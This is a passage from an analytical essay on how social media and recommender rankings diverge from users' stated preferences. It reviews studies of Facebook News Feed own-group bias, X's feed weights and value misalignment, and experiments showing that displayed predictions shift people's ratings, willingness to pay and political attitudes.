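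Ranking can then enlarge a small bias. Suppose people click on 18% of own-group posts and 17% of out-group posts. Individual posts vary much more than that, so many out-group posts are more popular than many own-group ones. But software has to predict clicks on a new post from the average for similar posts. If the group is the only information it has about each post, it will predict 18% for every own-group post and 17% for every out-group post, and rank all the own-group posts first. Real systems use far more information, so the effect should be weaker, but it still favors own-group posts.

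### Choosing films in a hurry

To isolate the effect of haste, Agan and colleagues asked people recruited online to choose four films from a list of 42. Each film came with a real review under an invented name, such as "Amanda A." The names suggested a race and gender, and the researchers assigned them to reviews at random. They counted a reviewer as own-group if the name suggested the participant's race or gender. Participants got a link to watch one of their chosen films, so they had some reason to choose well.

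About half the participants had 15 minutes and read that this was plenty of time. The others had 5 minutes, read that this was not much time, and saw a clock counting down in milliseconds. The pressure was fairly mild. In the first experiment, rushed participants spent an average of 3.8 minutes, and the others spent 5.7.

The researchers then trained one recommender on data from 70% of the rushed participants and another on data from 70% of the unhurried ones, and had both rank films for the remaining participants. The recommenders used ten inputs, including the film's rating, the participant's favorite genre, and the race and gender of both participant and reviewer. The first experiment had 981 participants, whose racial makeup roughly matched that of the United States. The second had 753 participants, all white men.

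| Experiment | Condition | Own-group advantage in people's choices | Own-group advantage in the recommender's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Unhurried | 1.4 percentage points | 1.0 places |
| First | Rushed | 3.1 points | 2.7 places |
| Second | Unhurried | 0.8 points | 1.9 places |
| Second | Rushed | 0.5 points | 3.3 places |

As predicted, rushed participants in the first experiment favored their own group more, and so did the recommender trained on their choices. However, the estimate of the human effect is imprecise. In the study's regression, rushing widened the gap by an estimated 2.1 points (95% confidence interval about 0.1 to 4.1).

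The second experiment is harder to fit to the hypothesis. Rushing did not measurably change how much the white men favored their own group, yet the recommender trained on rushed choices was still the more biased one. Agan and colleagues take this as evidence that an algorithm can reveal a bias too small to detect in the choices. Averaging can do this by removing noise, but it also preserves chance patterns in the training data. If own-group reviewers happened to be attached to slightly more appealing films in one batch of that data, the recommender would favor them in every ranking it made. The second experiment is too small to rule out an effect of rushing as large as the first one's, so I would treat it as uninformative about haste rather than as evidence that haste has no effect.

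A larger repeat may settle the matter. In a registry entry also titled *Automating Automaticity*, Agan (2025) planned two comparisons, each with 1,600 white men. The rushed group would have a 5-minute limit in one and a 1-minute limit in the other, because the researchers do not know how fast people have to go before they choose automatically. The entry lists no results.

A third experiment tested what happens when people choose from a biased ranking. The 757 participants were again white men, and all were rushed. Some saw the films in random order, and the others saw them in an order set by a recommender trained on rushed choices from the second experiment. The recommender moved own-group reviewers up by about 8 places, as much as it moved up films in a participant's favorite genre. The own-group advantage in choices was 3.5 points larger with the recommender's order than with the random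 one. Agan and colleagues call this a "double penalty", since out-group items are disadvantaged first by the ranking and again by the chooser. Some of the increase may come from the instructions, because only the second group was told that the order reflected what they would like most.

### Auditing Facebook in the United States and India

Between March and October 2020, the researchers interviewed 662 Facebook users in the United States over Zoom. Participants shared their screens and scrolled through the first 60 posts in their feeds, excluding advertisements. They rated each post by a person from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). The interviewer recorded the post's position in the feed and, without telling the participant, the poster's apparent race. An out-group friend was one whose apparent race differed from the participant's. Interviewers also guessed each participant's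 race, and their guesses matched the participants' self-descriptions 85% of the time.

Of these participants, 436 also went through their first 60 friend suggestions and rated how familiar each person was, again from 1 to 7.

The Indian audit followed the same procedure but defined groups by religion, which interviewers inferred from names. It recruited about 200 people through colleges, and the analysis of posts covers 183 of them. Neither sample was representative of its country. The Americans were 27 years old on average, about two-thirds were women and about 40% were Asian. The Indians were 23 on average, and 30% were Muslim, twice the national share.

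The main analysis compares the positions of own-group and out-group items that a participant rated equally, after adjusting for how each person used the scale. The table shows how many places higher own-group items ranked, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Sample | Posts in News Feed | Friend suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.19 (0.21) | −0.24 (0.22) |
| United States, reweighted to match the population | 1.19 (0.42) | 0.35 (0.45) |
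| India | 1.11 (0.40) | 0.15 (0.35) |

News Feed favored the user's own group in both countries, and neither audit detected favoritism in friend suggestions.

The one-place difference, out of 60, is substantial compared with the effect of people's own ratings of how much they wanted to see a post. In the American sample, a post that a participant rated one standard deviation above their average ranked only 1.7 places higher. Coming from someone of the user's own race raised a post's rank by about 70% as much. It also raised the post's chance of reaching the top ten by 2.2 percentage points, from a base of about 17%. In India the top-ten difference was 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero. *Essays on Imperfect Humans and Imperfect Algorithms* (Davenport, 2022), a thesis containing an earlier draft of the study, reports that own-group posts were up to 25% more likely to reach the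 top five, but that figure is the largest of several comparisons.

### What participants said they wanted to see

American participants rated own-group and out-group posts almost identically, with about 25% of each falling in the top quarter of ratings. In India, the shares of own-group and out-group posts differed significantly in only one of the four quarters. The feed thus favored users' own groups even though users, on average, did not say they wanted it to.

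Agan and colleagues also compare ratings with behavior. Own-group posts made up 44.7% of the posts that American participants most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten that Facebook showed them, and 59.9% of the last ten that a subset of 102 participants had reacted to or commented on. These percentages may not be comparable, so the apparent increase in bias from stated preferences to ranking to reactions may not be real. The study's other figures imply that own-group friends wrote about 63% of the personal posts in the first ten places, so the total behind the 50.5% probably includes companies' posts. Own-group friends also wrote 60% of all the personal posts in the audit, so if the 59.9% covers only personal posts, users who reacted at random would have produced about the same figure.

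That matters because the reactions are the study's only direct evidence of how Facebook users behaved toward the two groups. The audits measure the ranking well, but they give mostly indirect evidence of the biased behavior that is supposed to explain it.

### Whether automaticity explains the gap

The two algorithms differ in many ways besides how hastily people behave when using them. In a separate survey, 300 Facebook users described their friend choices as more deliberate than their reactions to posts on all nine measures, but the combined difference was only 0.22 standard deviations. News Feed also ranks posts from people the user already knows, and can use their past interactions to do so. Facebook (2021) explained in an engineering post that a user who often interacts with a friend is likely to see that friend's posts higher up. If people's closest friends tend to share their race,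 thoughtful comments to those friends could move posts from their own racial group up the feed, even if no one acted hastily.

Agan and colleagues checked part of this explanation by asking 120 participants how they knew each person who had posted. Among posts from people outside the family, the own-group advantage was still 1.16 places. But the check separates only family from everyone else, so it doesn't distinguish close friends from distant acquaintances. The researchers acknowledge that the audits don't isolate automaticity cleanly, and Davenport gives this as the reason for running the film experiments. The causal argument therefore relies heavily on the first of those experiments.

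The study may also have found no bias in friend suggestions because its estimates were too imprecise to detect it. This is a minor concern in the original American sample, where the confidence interval excludes an own-group advantage above 0.19 places, but the Indian interval extends to 0.84. Treating the two Indian estimates as independent gives a difference between the algorithms of about 1 place, with an interval from roughly −0.1 to 2, so the Indian data alone do not establish that the algorithms differ. When the American sample is reweighted to match the population, the estimate for friend suggestions changes sign and its interval reaches 1.2 places, which is as large as the effect in News Feed. Agan and colleagues call the reweighted results similar to the originals, which is fair for News Feed but overstates the similarity for friend suggestions.

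Participants may also have adjusted their answers to avoid looking prejudiced. If they secretly preferred posts from their own group, News Feed might have predicted their preferences correctly. The researchers' better reply is that participants did not know the study concerned race, and that none of the 50 they asked guessed it. They also argue that hiding a preference would have required keeping a running tally across 60 posts. That seems unnecessary, since a participant could have been a little generous to each out-group friend while an interviewer watched.

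Their remaining argument is that shading should have affected the friend suggestions as well. But participants rated how familiar those people were, not how much they wanted them as friends, and nobody needs to hide a prejudice when saying whether they recognize someone. Because participants weren't asked whom they wanted as friends, the audit also cannot show whether People You May Know matched what users wanted. It shows only that the software did not noticeably favor one group among equally familiar people.

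There is fairly strong evidence that News Feed ranked own-group posts above equally rated out-group posts in 2020, but weaker evidence that quick behavior caused the difference.

### Correcting for quick behavior

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, suggests why platforms might depend on quick behavior even when they also record slower behavior. Fast reactions are more frequent and more consistent across people, so they are easier to predict, and a system rewarded for accurate prediction will favor them. Lerman offers no new data for this argument, but it fits a survey of 576 adults by Agan and colleagues, in which people reported putting very different amounts of thought into different actions on the same platform.

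Agan and colleagues propose two corrections. The first applies a small sample's answers to everyone, like the survey of smart pantry owners. If people in the sample click on posts by distant acquaintances less than their answers suggest, the platform would rank such posts higher for all users. It would not need data on anyone's race, as long as its other data captured the pattern.

The second correction requires two behaviors, one more automatic than the other, but no survey of what people want. Suppose the own-group advantage is 6 points in likes and 2 points in comments. If comments are a third as biased as likes, the whole advantage is bias, and the user has no deliberate preference for either group. If comments are half as biased, the bias in likes is 8 points, and the user would on reflection slightly prefer the out-group. The platform therefore has to estimate how biased comments are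 relative to likes, and it can't get that ratio by asking people how carefully they comment. People may also comment for reasons unrelated to deliberation, such as knowing someone well.

Facebook already used surveys around the time of the audits. It wrote in January 2021 that it weighted predicted likes, comments and shares according to which actions people described as meaningful. Such weights can favor comments over likes, but they cannot remove a bias within the predicted likes or the predicted comments. That April, Facebook's *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (2021) announced plans to ask people about posts that drew many angry reactions.

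The audits cover only the 2020 version of the feed, which has since changed. According to *Facebook Feed AI system*, which Facebook's parent company, Meta, updated in June 2026, a separate system now selects suggested posts from outside a user's connections. The software that ranks posts from friends and followed pages predicts, among other things, how likely the user is to scroll past a post. One input is how often the user has quickly scrolled past the same friend's posts in the previous seven days. Quick scrolling is highly automatic, and this input is tied to a particular person, so it could carry the kind of bias the study describes. The system also uses slower signals, such as how often someone searches for a friend. Only a new audit could show whether the own-group advantage has grown or shrunk.

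Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking viewers of short videos, "How well does this video match your interests?" The company's earlier rules for identifying people's interests had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that fewer than half of the matches they identified were right, according to viewers.

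## X: what the feed selects and what its users say they want

Like the Facebook audits, two audits of X (Twitter until July 2023) compared a feed's ranking with its users' own statements, this time on a feed that carries a lot of political argument. Participants answered questions about individual posts in the first audit and about their values in life in the second. Both audits found that the ranking software promotes some material that clashes with what users say. The clash is easier to interpret in the first audit because participants judged the posts directly.

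### Angrier posts, slightly better ratings

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 American Twitter users recruited in February 2023 and collected two lists of posts for each. A browser extension copied the first ten posts in the person's personalized feed, covering the page so that they couldn't read ahead. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten most recent posts from the accounts the person followed, which matches the chronological feed that Twitter offered as an alternative. The second list depends on whom people follow and not on what they click, so comparing the two helps separate the algorithm's influence from a person's own taste for angry accounts. The separation isn't complete, because people are more likely to follow accounts that the algorithm has already shown them.

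Participants then rated the posts from both lists in random order. For each post, they judged how its author felt, how it made them feel, whether it was political and, if so, whether it was hostile to the other side. They also said whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like it, scored as −1 for "no", 0 for "indifferent" and 1 for "yes". More than half of them took part more than once, so the researchers had 1,730 pairs of lists.

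| Measure | Chronological feed | Personalized feed | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Reader's anger (0 to 4) | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Posts hostile to the other political side | 8.5% | 11.6% | 0.24 |
| Wanting such posts (−1 to 1), all posts | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Wanting such posts (−1 to 1), political posts | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

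The averages come from the supplement to the study's preprint, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023). The differences look smaller in these averages than in the last column, which divides each difference by the spread of participants' averages. Participants' averages vary less than single posts do, so a small change in the feed can look like a large effect in that column. The personalized feed contained about one more hostile post in every 32 than the chronological feed did. That is an increase of over a third, and the extra posts accumulate for someone who reads Twitter every day.

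Anger rose most among political posts, where authors seemed angrier by 0.75 standard deviations. Participants also felt worse about the other political side after reading posts from the personalized feed. The researchers had expected a company that wants people to return to make them happier and less angry, but readers reported more of all four emotions, happiness included. When GPT-4, a language model, judged the posts instead of the readers, the results pointed the same way. The study covers only reactions to single posts, so it can't show whether the feelings last. (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the feed's effect on political attitudes in an experiment.)

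Users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better than the chronological feed overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political selection less. Since they rated political and other posts about equally in the chronological feed, the algorithm must have improved on that feed outside politics. The overall gain was tiny, even though a feed sorted only by time should be easy to beat. Twitter's own randomized experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the personalized feed. Judged by time spent, the algorithm would therefore have looked like a clear success, even though users rated the two feeds almost equally.

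Participants wanted the political posts the algorithm selected a little less than those in the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues summarize this result by writing that users "do not prefer" the algorithm's political posts, which is true only relative to the chronological feed. "Yes" answers still outnumbered "no" answers by 47 percentage points for the algorithm's political posts, so most participants were not seeing a feed they disliked.

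### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a different feed. For each person, they pooled the posts from both lists, about 18 distinct posts on average, and kept the ten that the person most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. The new feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisan content than Twitter's ranking, fewer hostile posts, and more happiness.

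Almost all of the reduction in partisan content came from dropping posts by the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell because the new feed showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while it showed about as many attacks on the other side as Twitter's feed did. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ measurably between the feeds. A platform that adopted this ranking might report a large drop in hostile content while its users saw more one-sided feeds.

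Agan and colleagues found the reverse on Facebook, where users' ratings favored their own racial or religious group less than the ranking did. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favor their political side deliberately as well as by reflex. If so, slowing people down or asking them what they want would not remove the bias, because they would endorse it on reflection.

If people say they want fewer posts from their opponents, a one-sided feed satisfies their stated preferences. Calling it harmful requires another standard, such as how well readers understand their opponents or the health of public debate, and the study measured neither. Readers' answers may also reflect the particular posts they were shown. The algorithm had picked about half of these because they were likely to provoke reactions, so the ones from opponents may have been unusually unpleasant. The same readers might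 have welcomed a civil post from the other side if the pool had contained one.

The trade-off also seems to depend on how ties are broken. An average rating near 0.5 means at least half of the answers were "yes", about nine of the 18 posts, so random tie-breaking must have decided many of the last places. When the researchers broke ties in favor of posts without hostility, they greatly reduced hostile content without increasing readers' exposure to their own side. They tested this only on posts that people had already rated, whereas a real platform would have to predict most of the ratings.

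Companies may have a commercial reason to consider what users say they want when ranking posts. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that using surveys about individual posts in ranking can improve user retention. They also cite an experiment in which moving hostile posts down the feed did not reduce liking or sharing.

### Nineteen values and two feeds

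Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked people about their principles instead of about posts. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each person completed a survey based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes tradition, caring, tolerance and hedonism. The values fall into four clusters:

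- self-transcendence, which covers concern for other people and for nature
- self-enhancement, which covers power and achievement
- openness to change
- conservation, which in Schwartz's scheme means preserving order, tradition and security

The researchers used a language model they had trained on human judgments to identify the same values in posts, and adjusted for differences in how people read the same post. A browser extension collected posts from X's Following feed, which contains only posts from accounts the user follows, and from For You, the default, personalized feed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in For You.

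The algorithm promoted posts expressing conservation values the most, especially those about following rules, keeping society safe and upholding tradition. It demoted posts about caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature. The four clusters of values in Schwartz's theory are more informative here than its broader labels, "individualist" and "collectivist", because the algorithm promoted one cluster and demoted another under each label.

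Epstein and colleagues compared these results with each person's own priorities, using a rank correlation. It equals 1 if the algorithm promotes values in the same order as the person ranks them, −1 if the order is exactly reversed, and 0 if the two are unrelated. The average correlation with people's values was 0.30 for posts from accounts they followed and −0.15 for the algorithm's promotion of those posts (95% confidence interval about −0.17 to −0.13). People chose accounts that fit their values fairly well, but the algorithm slightly favored posts expressing values they held less strongly.

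The feed as a whole can still reflect what its users say they want when the correlation for promotion is negative. Suppose someone who values caring more than tradition follows accounts that publish 60 posts about caring and 20 about tradition. If the algorithm promotes 10% of the caring posts and 20% of the tradition posts, the person sees six posts about caring and four about tradition, even though the algorithm promotes tradition posts at twice the rate. The analysis also covers only posts from followed accounts. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election*, an audit discussed below, found that such posts made up only 20% of the For You feed, so most of what people see there may lie outside the comparison.

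The correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A preregistered replication gave −0.20 and 0.04, which supported the difference between the parties but not the claim that the algorithm works against Republicans' values. *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, the researchers' article for a general audience in Fast Company Middle East, describes the misalignment as more than four times larger for Democrats. That ratio means little because the Republican correlation is close to zero and changes sign in the replication.

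The partisan gap may also have a simpler explanation. Epstein and colleagues appear to compare everyone's priorities with a single list of promoted values, estimated across all users. If so, Democrats would score lower because they put less weight on tradition and security, even if the algorithm promoted the same values to everyone. The gap would still be real, but it wouldn't show that the algorithm had learned something different about Democrats.

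### Likes that fit and replies that clash

The researchers begin their explanation of the tilt with the different ways people react to posts. For 24 hours, the browser extension also recorded which posts participants liked, reposted and replied to. The table gives the correlation between participants' values and the values in those posts.

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
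| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly like and repost posts that fit their values. Their replies are nearly unrelated to their values, though Democrats reply slightly more to posts that clash with theirs. If the algorithm gives replies a large weight, it will learn much from arguments, show people more of the kind of posts they argue with, and collect more replies. But likes and reposts made up over 93% of the recorded actions, and both went mainly to posts that fit users' values, so Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university news article, overstates this in reporting that users engage more with content they disagree with.

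Replies were only 6.8% of actions, but a large weight can make up for their rarity. Twitter's 2023 weights were 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. If a user took 1,000 actions, 68 of them replies and the rest likes, the likes would contribute 466 points and the replies 918, or about two-thirds of the total. If the rest were reposts instead, replies would still contribute about half. The mechanism is therefore arithmetically plausible, at least if the algorithm predicts each action about as often as it happens.

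There is little direct evidence for it. The analysis of personal reactions uses 961 actions by 149 participants. Replies make up 6.8% of those actions, or about 65, divided between two parties. A correlation of −0.07 from so few replies could easily be noise. In their article for general readers, the researchers call the heavy weight on replies a "smoking gun", but in the paper they are more careful and leave the causal test to future work.

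The data also fit another explanation, in which users' own replies have little effect on their feeds. Posts that attracted the most likes, reposts and replies across X tended to express values closer to those of Republicans, so an algorithm that simply favored popular posts would give Democrats a feed that suited them less, however they behaved. To distinguish the two explanations, X could change how much weight the algorithm gives replies for a random group of users and check whether their feeds moved closer to their values.

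### What the published weights show

The weight X gave replies when Epstein and colleagues collected their data is unknown. They rely on the 27-to-1 ratio from Twitter's 2023 file, which was more than a year old by then. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, reported an early reading of that file in which a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, or 54 likes. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted soon afterward that Twitter had already updated the file once.

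X did not publish the weights again until August 2026. With the new weights, replies would supply 42% of the points in the example of 1,000 actions, down from two-thirds. According to *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026), a reply between two people who follow each other now gets a 15-point bonus, for a total of 20. The largest weights are negative, at −43.2 for marking a post "not interested" and −234 for reporting it. These penalties are the closest thing in the formula to a stated preference, though the model can predict complaints only from the complaints users actually make.

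The friends' bonus is X's main known response to the problem that Epstein and colleagues describe. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that X did not answer 404 Media's questions about the study. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded in a post that X no longer favored replies in this way. Bier wrote that "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor", and that the company had known angry replies led people to see more such posts. Bier also said that in July X gave the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, and that this reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

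Bier's account is the best support for the proposed mechanism because Bier saw the company's internal data. The claimed improvement is harder to assess, since Bier gave no figures and did not define ragebait. The published code adds 15 points to a friend's reply, which gives it four times the value of a stranger's. That same month, Moon (2026) reported a related change to the order of comments under a post in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*.

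X has kept adjusting the formula. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the code released in early December 2026, the X user Mick lists weights of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested", so one predicted "not interested" cancels almost 79 predicted likes. The code also contains a label for posts that fish for replies. According to X's description of the label, the ranking ignores predicted replies to such posts, which would address the problem more directly than a bonus for friends. Mick thinks the rule is already active, but the public code doesn't include the switch that would confirm this.

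Outsiders also have to trust that X runs the code it publishes. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said that people outside the company can run the ranking software. Commenters under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* objected that nobody can check whether the live site uses the same version. An audit that compares feeds with users' statements doesn't depend on whether it does, which is a good reason to repeat both studies now that the weights have changed.

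### When a clash is what the user wants

Someone who replies angrily to a post may be glad to have seen it. People argue for pleasure, to defend a cause or to correct an error, and they may want to know what their opponents think. Neither audit asked participants whether they were happy with the arguments they had joined. The closest evidence is the ratings collected by Milli and colleagues, which suggest that people want the algorithm's angrier political selection a little less. Asked for their main reason for using Twitter, about 49% of the same participants named entertainment and 36% staying informed, while 3% named expressing opinions and 2% seeing different points of view. Some may still enjoy arguing as a secondary pleasure, but it is unlikely that most people came to Twitter mainly to argue.

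The objection applies more strongly to the study by Epstein and colleagues, because a person's general values are a poor guide to which posts they want. Someone can rank caring above all other values and open X to read about football. The accounts people choose to follow match their values with a correlation of only 0.30, so a feed that showed people exactly what they wanted might not score much higher. A person who prizes tolerance might also seek out posts that offend their other values. Epstein told 404 Media that many people probably care about seeing diverse content, and that this wish may be missing from the 19 values.

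A feed built on values could also become as one-sided as the feed that Milli and colleagues built from ratings. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) have tested controls that let users rank posts by the values they choose, and Epstein called the prospect of "value echo chambers" a "very scary and dark reality". Asking users about individual posts avoids the vagueness of asking about general values, but it takes far more of their time and also encourages quick answers. A participant who rates 20 posts in a row may reject an opponent's post almost as automatically as another user would reply to it.

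Both samples were American, and the one in Milli and colleagues' study was also young and 77% left-leaning. In a country with more than two large parties, hostility to "the other side" would be harder to define, and the link between parties and values could differ. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) found that politicians of the far-right AfD wrote 15.2% of German politicians' posts but accounted for about 37.9% of the politicians' posts in the For You feed. The BSW, a left-wing populist party, wrote 1.4% and accounted for 10.6%. Both parties may be overrepresented because their posts attract more likes and reposts than their rivals' posts. These figures show that X can amplify parties at both ends of the political spectrum, but not whether German users wanted to see the posts.

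## Experiments in which recommendations changed people's preferences

The audits of Facebook and X compared rankings with what users said they wanted, without accounting for any influence the rankings had on those wants. Showing someone a prediction can change what they do next. A person told they will probably give a show 4.5 stars may rate it higher than they otherwise would have, and the platform will then count its prediction as accurate.

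### Showing people the wrong prediction

In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, a 2011 workshop paper, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested whether recommendations change people's preferences by showing them false predictions. In the first of three laboratory experiments, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known situation comedy and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. Most of them also saw a rating that a recommender system had supposedly predicted for them, but the researchers had assigned them either 1.5 or 4.5 at random. Some people saw this rating before the episode and others afterward, just before giving their own. The researchers told one further group that the system was in an early stage of development.

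| When people saw the prediction | Average rating after seeing 1.5 | Average rating after seeing 4.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode, from an "early stage" system | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 stars. The gap of 0.70 stars equals 0.71 standard deviations, a medium-to-large effect. The gap for the unfinished system was too small to distinguish from zero. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) conclude in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences* that people respond to how reliable a system seems. That may be right, but this experiment doesn't establish it, because the two gaps differ by 0.45 stars with a standard error of about 0.35.

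The second experiment used a working recommender and 197 new participants. The researchers showed some of its predictions unaltered and raised or lowered others by 1.5 stars. Relative to the system's real predictions, people who saw a raised prediction rated their show 0.52 stars higher than people who saw a lowered one. Showing unaltered predictions had no detectable effect compared with showing none.

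In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes shown beside predicted ratings that were off by as much as 1.5 stars in either direction. For each star of error, their ratings moved an average of 0.35 stars in the same direction, although a few people's ratings moved the opposite way.

Such shifts make a system look more accurate than it is. When people saw no prediction, they rated the jokes 0.04 stars below the system's real estimate. When the display overstated that estimate by 1.5 stars, they rated the jokes 0.53 stars above the real estimate. The displayed number was therefore off by 0.97 stars on average instead of 1.54, so showing people the prediction removed more than a third of its error.

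A single error should fade, however, if people's ratings always move about a third of the way toward the prediction. Suppose someone would give a certain kind of joke 3 stars, but the system predicts 4.5. They rate it about 3.5. If the system uses each rating as its next prediction, their next two ratings are about 3.2 and 3.1. But a shop that added 1.5 stars to every estimate would keep ratings about 0.8 stars too high for as long as it did so.

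The researchers found similar effects on how much people would pay. The Lowdown Blog (2018) reprints their account of three experiments in which 169 college students said what they would pay for songs. In the first, the students saw random star ratings that they believed reflected their own tastes. Each extra star raised the price they would pay by 10–15%, according to the University of Minnesota's Carlson School. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* adds that the ratings still affected what people would pay when they had to listen to a sample of the song just before naming a price.

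### A new answer, a new taste or new information

Seeing the number on the screen may have changed only the participants' answers, moving them closer to that number, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Or their tastes may have changed, so that they would now choose the show again. They may instead have treated the prediction as information, much as they would a friend's recommendation.

The timing result is the best evidence that predictions changed people's answers. A prediction shown after the episode could not have affected how much people enjoyed watching it, yet it moved their ratings nearly as much as one shown beforehand. Adomavicius and colleagues infer that people work out how much they liked something while answering the question. The song experiments suggest that people were not merely matching the number they saw, since they saw stars and answered with prices. But the television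 and joke experiments collected ratings on the spot, so they cannot show a lasting change of taste. Testing for one would require inviting people back later and seeing what they chose without predictions.

Using the prediction as information could also be reasonable. Someone unsure what they thought of a sitcom might sensibly trust a system that has data on thousands of similar viewers, and trust it less if it is unfinished. The random numbers contained no information, but participants could not have known that. This explanation fits less well with songs people had just sampled, though a sample may leave someone unsure how much they would enjoy owning the song.

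Even honest ratings help only if they match the reader's tastes. *Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2026) reports an online experiment in which average ratings raised participants' earnings when everyone ranked the products the same way. When tastes differed, average ratings did not change overall earnings but shifted them toward whichever type of consumer the early ratings happened to favor.

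### Information and exposure on MovieLens

A recommendation also draws attention to something people might never have considered. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) tried to separate this effect from that of the information a recommendation provides. They ran their experiment on MovieLens, which recommends films but doesn't stream them. The site is noncommercial, so users have little reason to suspect it of pushing particular films.

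For each of 1,006 users, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them into sets of three with nearly equal predictions. Within each set, they randomly assigned one film to each of three groups:

- control films, which the experiment neither recommended nor asked about
- exposure-only films, which could appear in a short survey that showed the poster and asked how many stars the user would expect to give the film and how sure they were
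- recommendation films, which could appear in the survey and also among the eight "top picks" on the home page

Over about six months in 2021, users watched 1.2% of the control films. Seeing a film in a survey raised this by 0.2 percentage points, and recommending it added another 1.8, for a total of 3.2%. (In the paper's introduction, the 1.8 points are instead the increase over control films, which would make the total 3.0%.) Recommending a film more than doubled the chance that a user would watch it, compared with only showing it in a survey.

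Whether the effect of exposure is small depends on how one counts viewings. If every new rating on the site counts as a viewing, exposure adds 1.1 points and recommendation adds 1.3. The stricter count is probably better, because showing people film posters in a survey also prompts them to rate films they saw years ago.

Aridor and colleagues attribute the extra effect of recommendation to information. Their evidence is that people were more likely to watch films they expected to like and felt sure about. Recommendation also increased the share of films whose details page users opened, from 1.2% to 5.7%, while exposure alone had no effect. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Goncalves and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the study, reports that information matters more than exposure, particularly for less experienced users.

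However, the measured changes in belief are tiny. On average, recommending a film didn't change how sure users were about their expected rating or how close that rating was to the site's prediction. Among the most uncertain users, it lowered uncertainty by 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1 and moved the expected rating 0.055 stars toward the prediction. Based on the study's estimates of how beliefs relate to viewing, changes of that size would raise the chance of watching by only about 0.1 points. Aridor and colleagues argue that their test understates the effect because it leaves out anyone the recommendation had already persuaded to watch the film.

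The recommended films and the survey films also differed in exposure. A top pick could appear on repeated visits, with a link to its trailer and synopsis, whereas a film in the survey appeared briefly and without a link. Some of the 1.8 points may come from repeated attention while people were looking for something to watch. The experiment shows that recommendations have a much larger effect than a single glance at a poster, but not how much of the difference comes from information.

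Watching a film also made users more certain about similar films, and people tend to choose what they feel certain about. A recommendation can therefore affect later choices through what the viewer learns, even if the software never updates its predictions.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, looked for lasting effects outside the laboratory. In the summer of 2023, they recruited active American users of X, randomly assigned them to the algorithmic or the chronological feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed the study. Before it began, 76% of participants had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure both the effects of switching the algorithm on and those of switching it off.

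| Outcome | Switching on (percentage points) | Switching off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
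| Followed any political activist account | +2.3 | −0.7 |

All the effects of switching on are statistically significant at the 5% level except the last, and none of the effects of switching off are. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It did not measurably change which party they identified with or how they felt about the two parties. These figures slightly understate the effect of using the feed, because 10–15% of participants did not stay on their assigned feed.

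Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry partly by the accounts people follow. The algorithm promotes conservative posts and shows users accounts they don't yet follow. Some users follow those accounts, whose posts then appear in the chronological feed too. Someone who switches the algorithm off therefore continues to read people they found through it. Any algorithm that later infers their interests from their follows will treat those accounts as their own choice. Both audits of X partly did the same.

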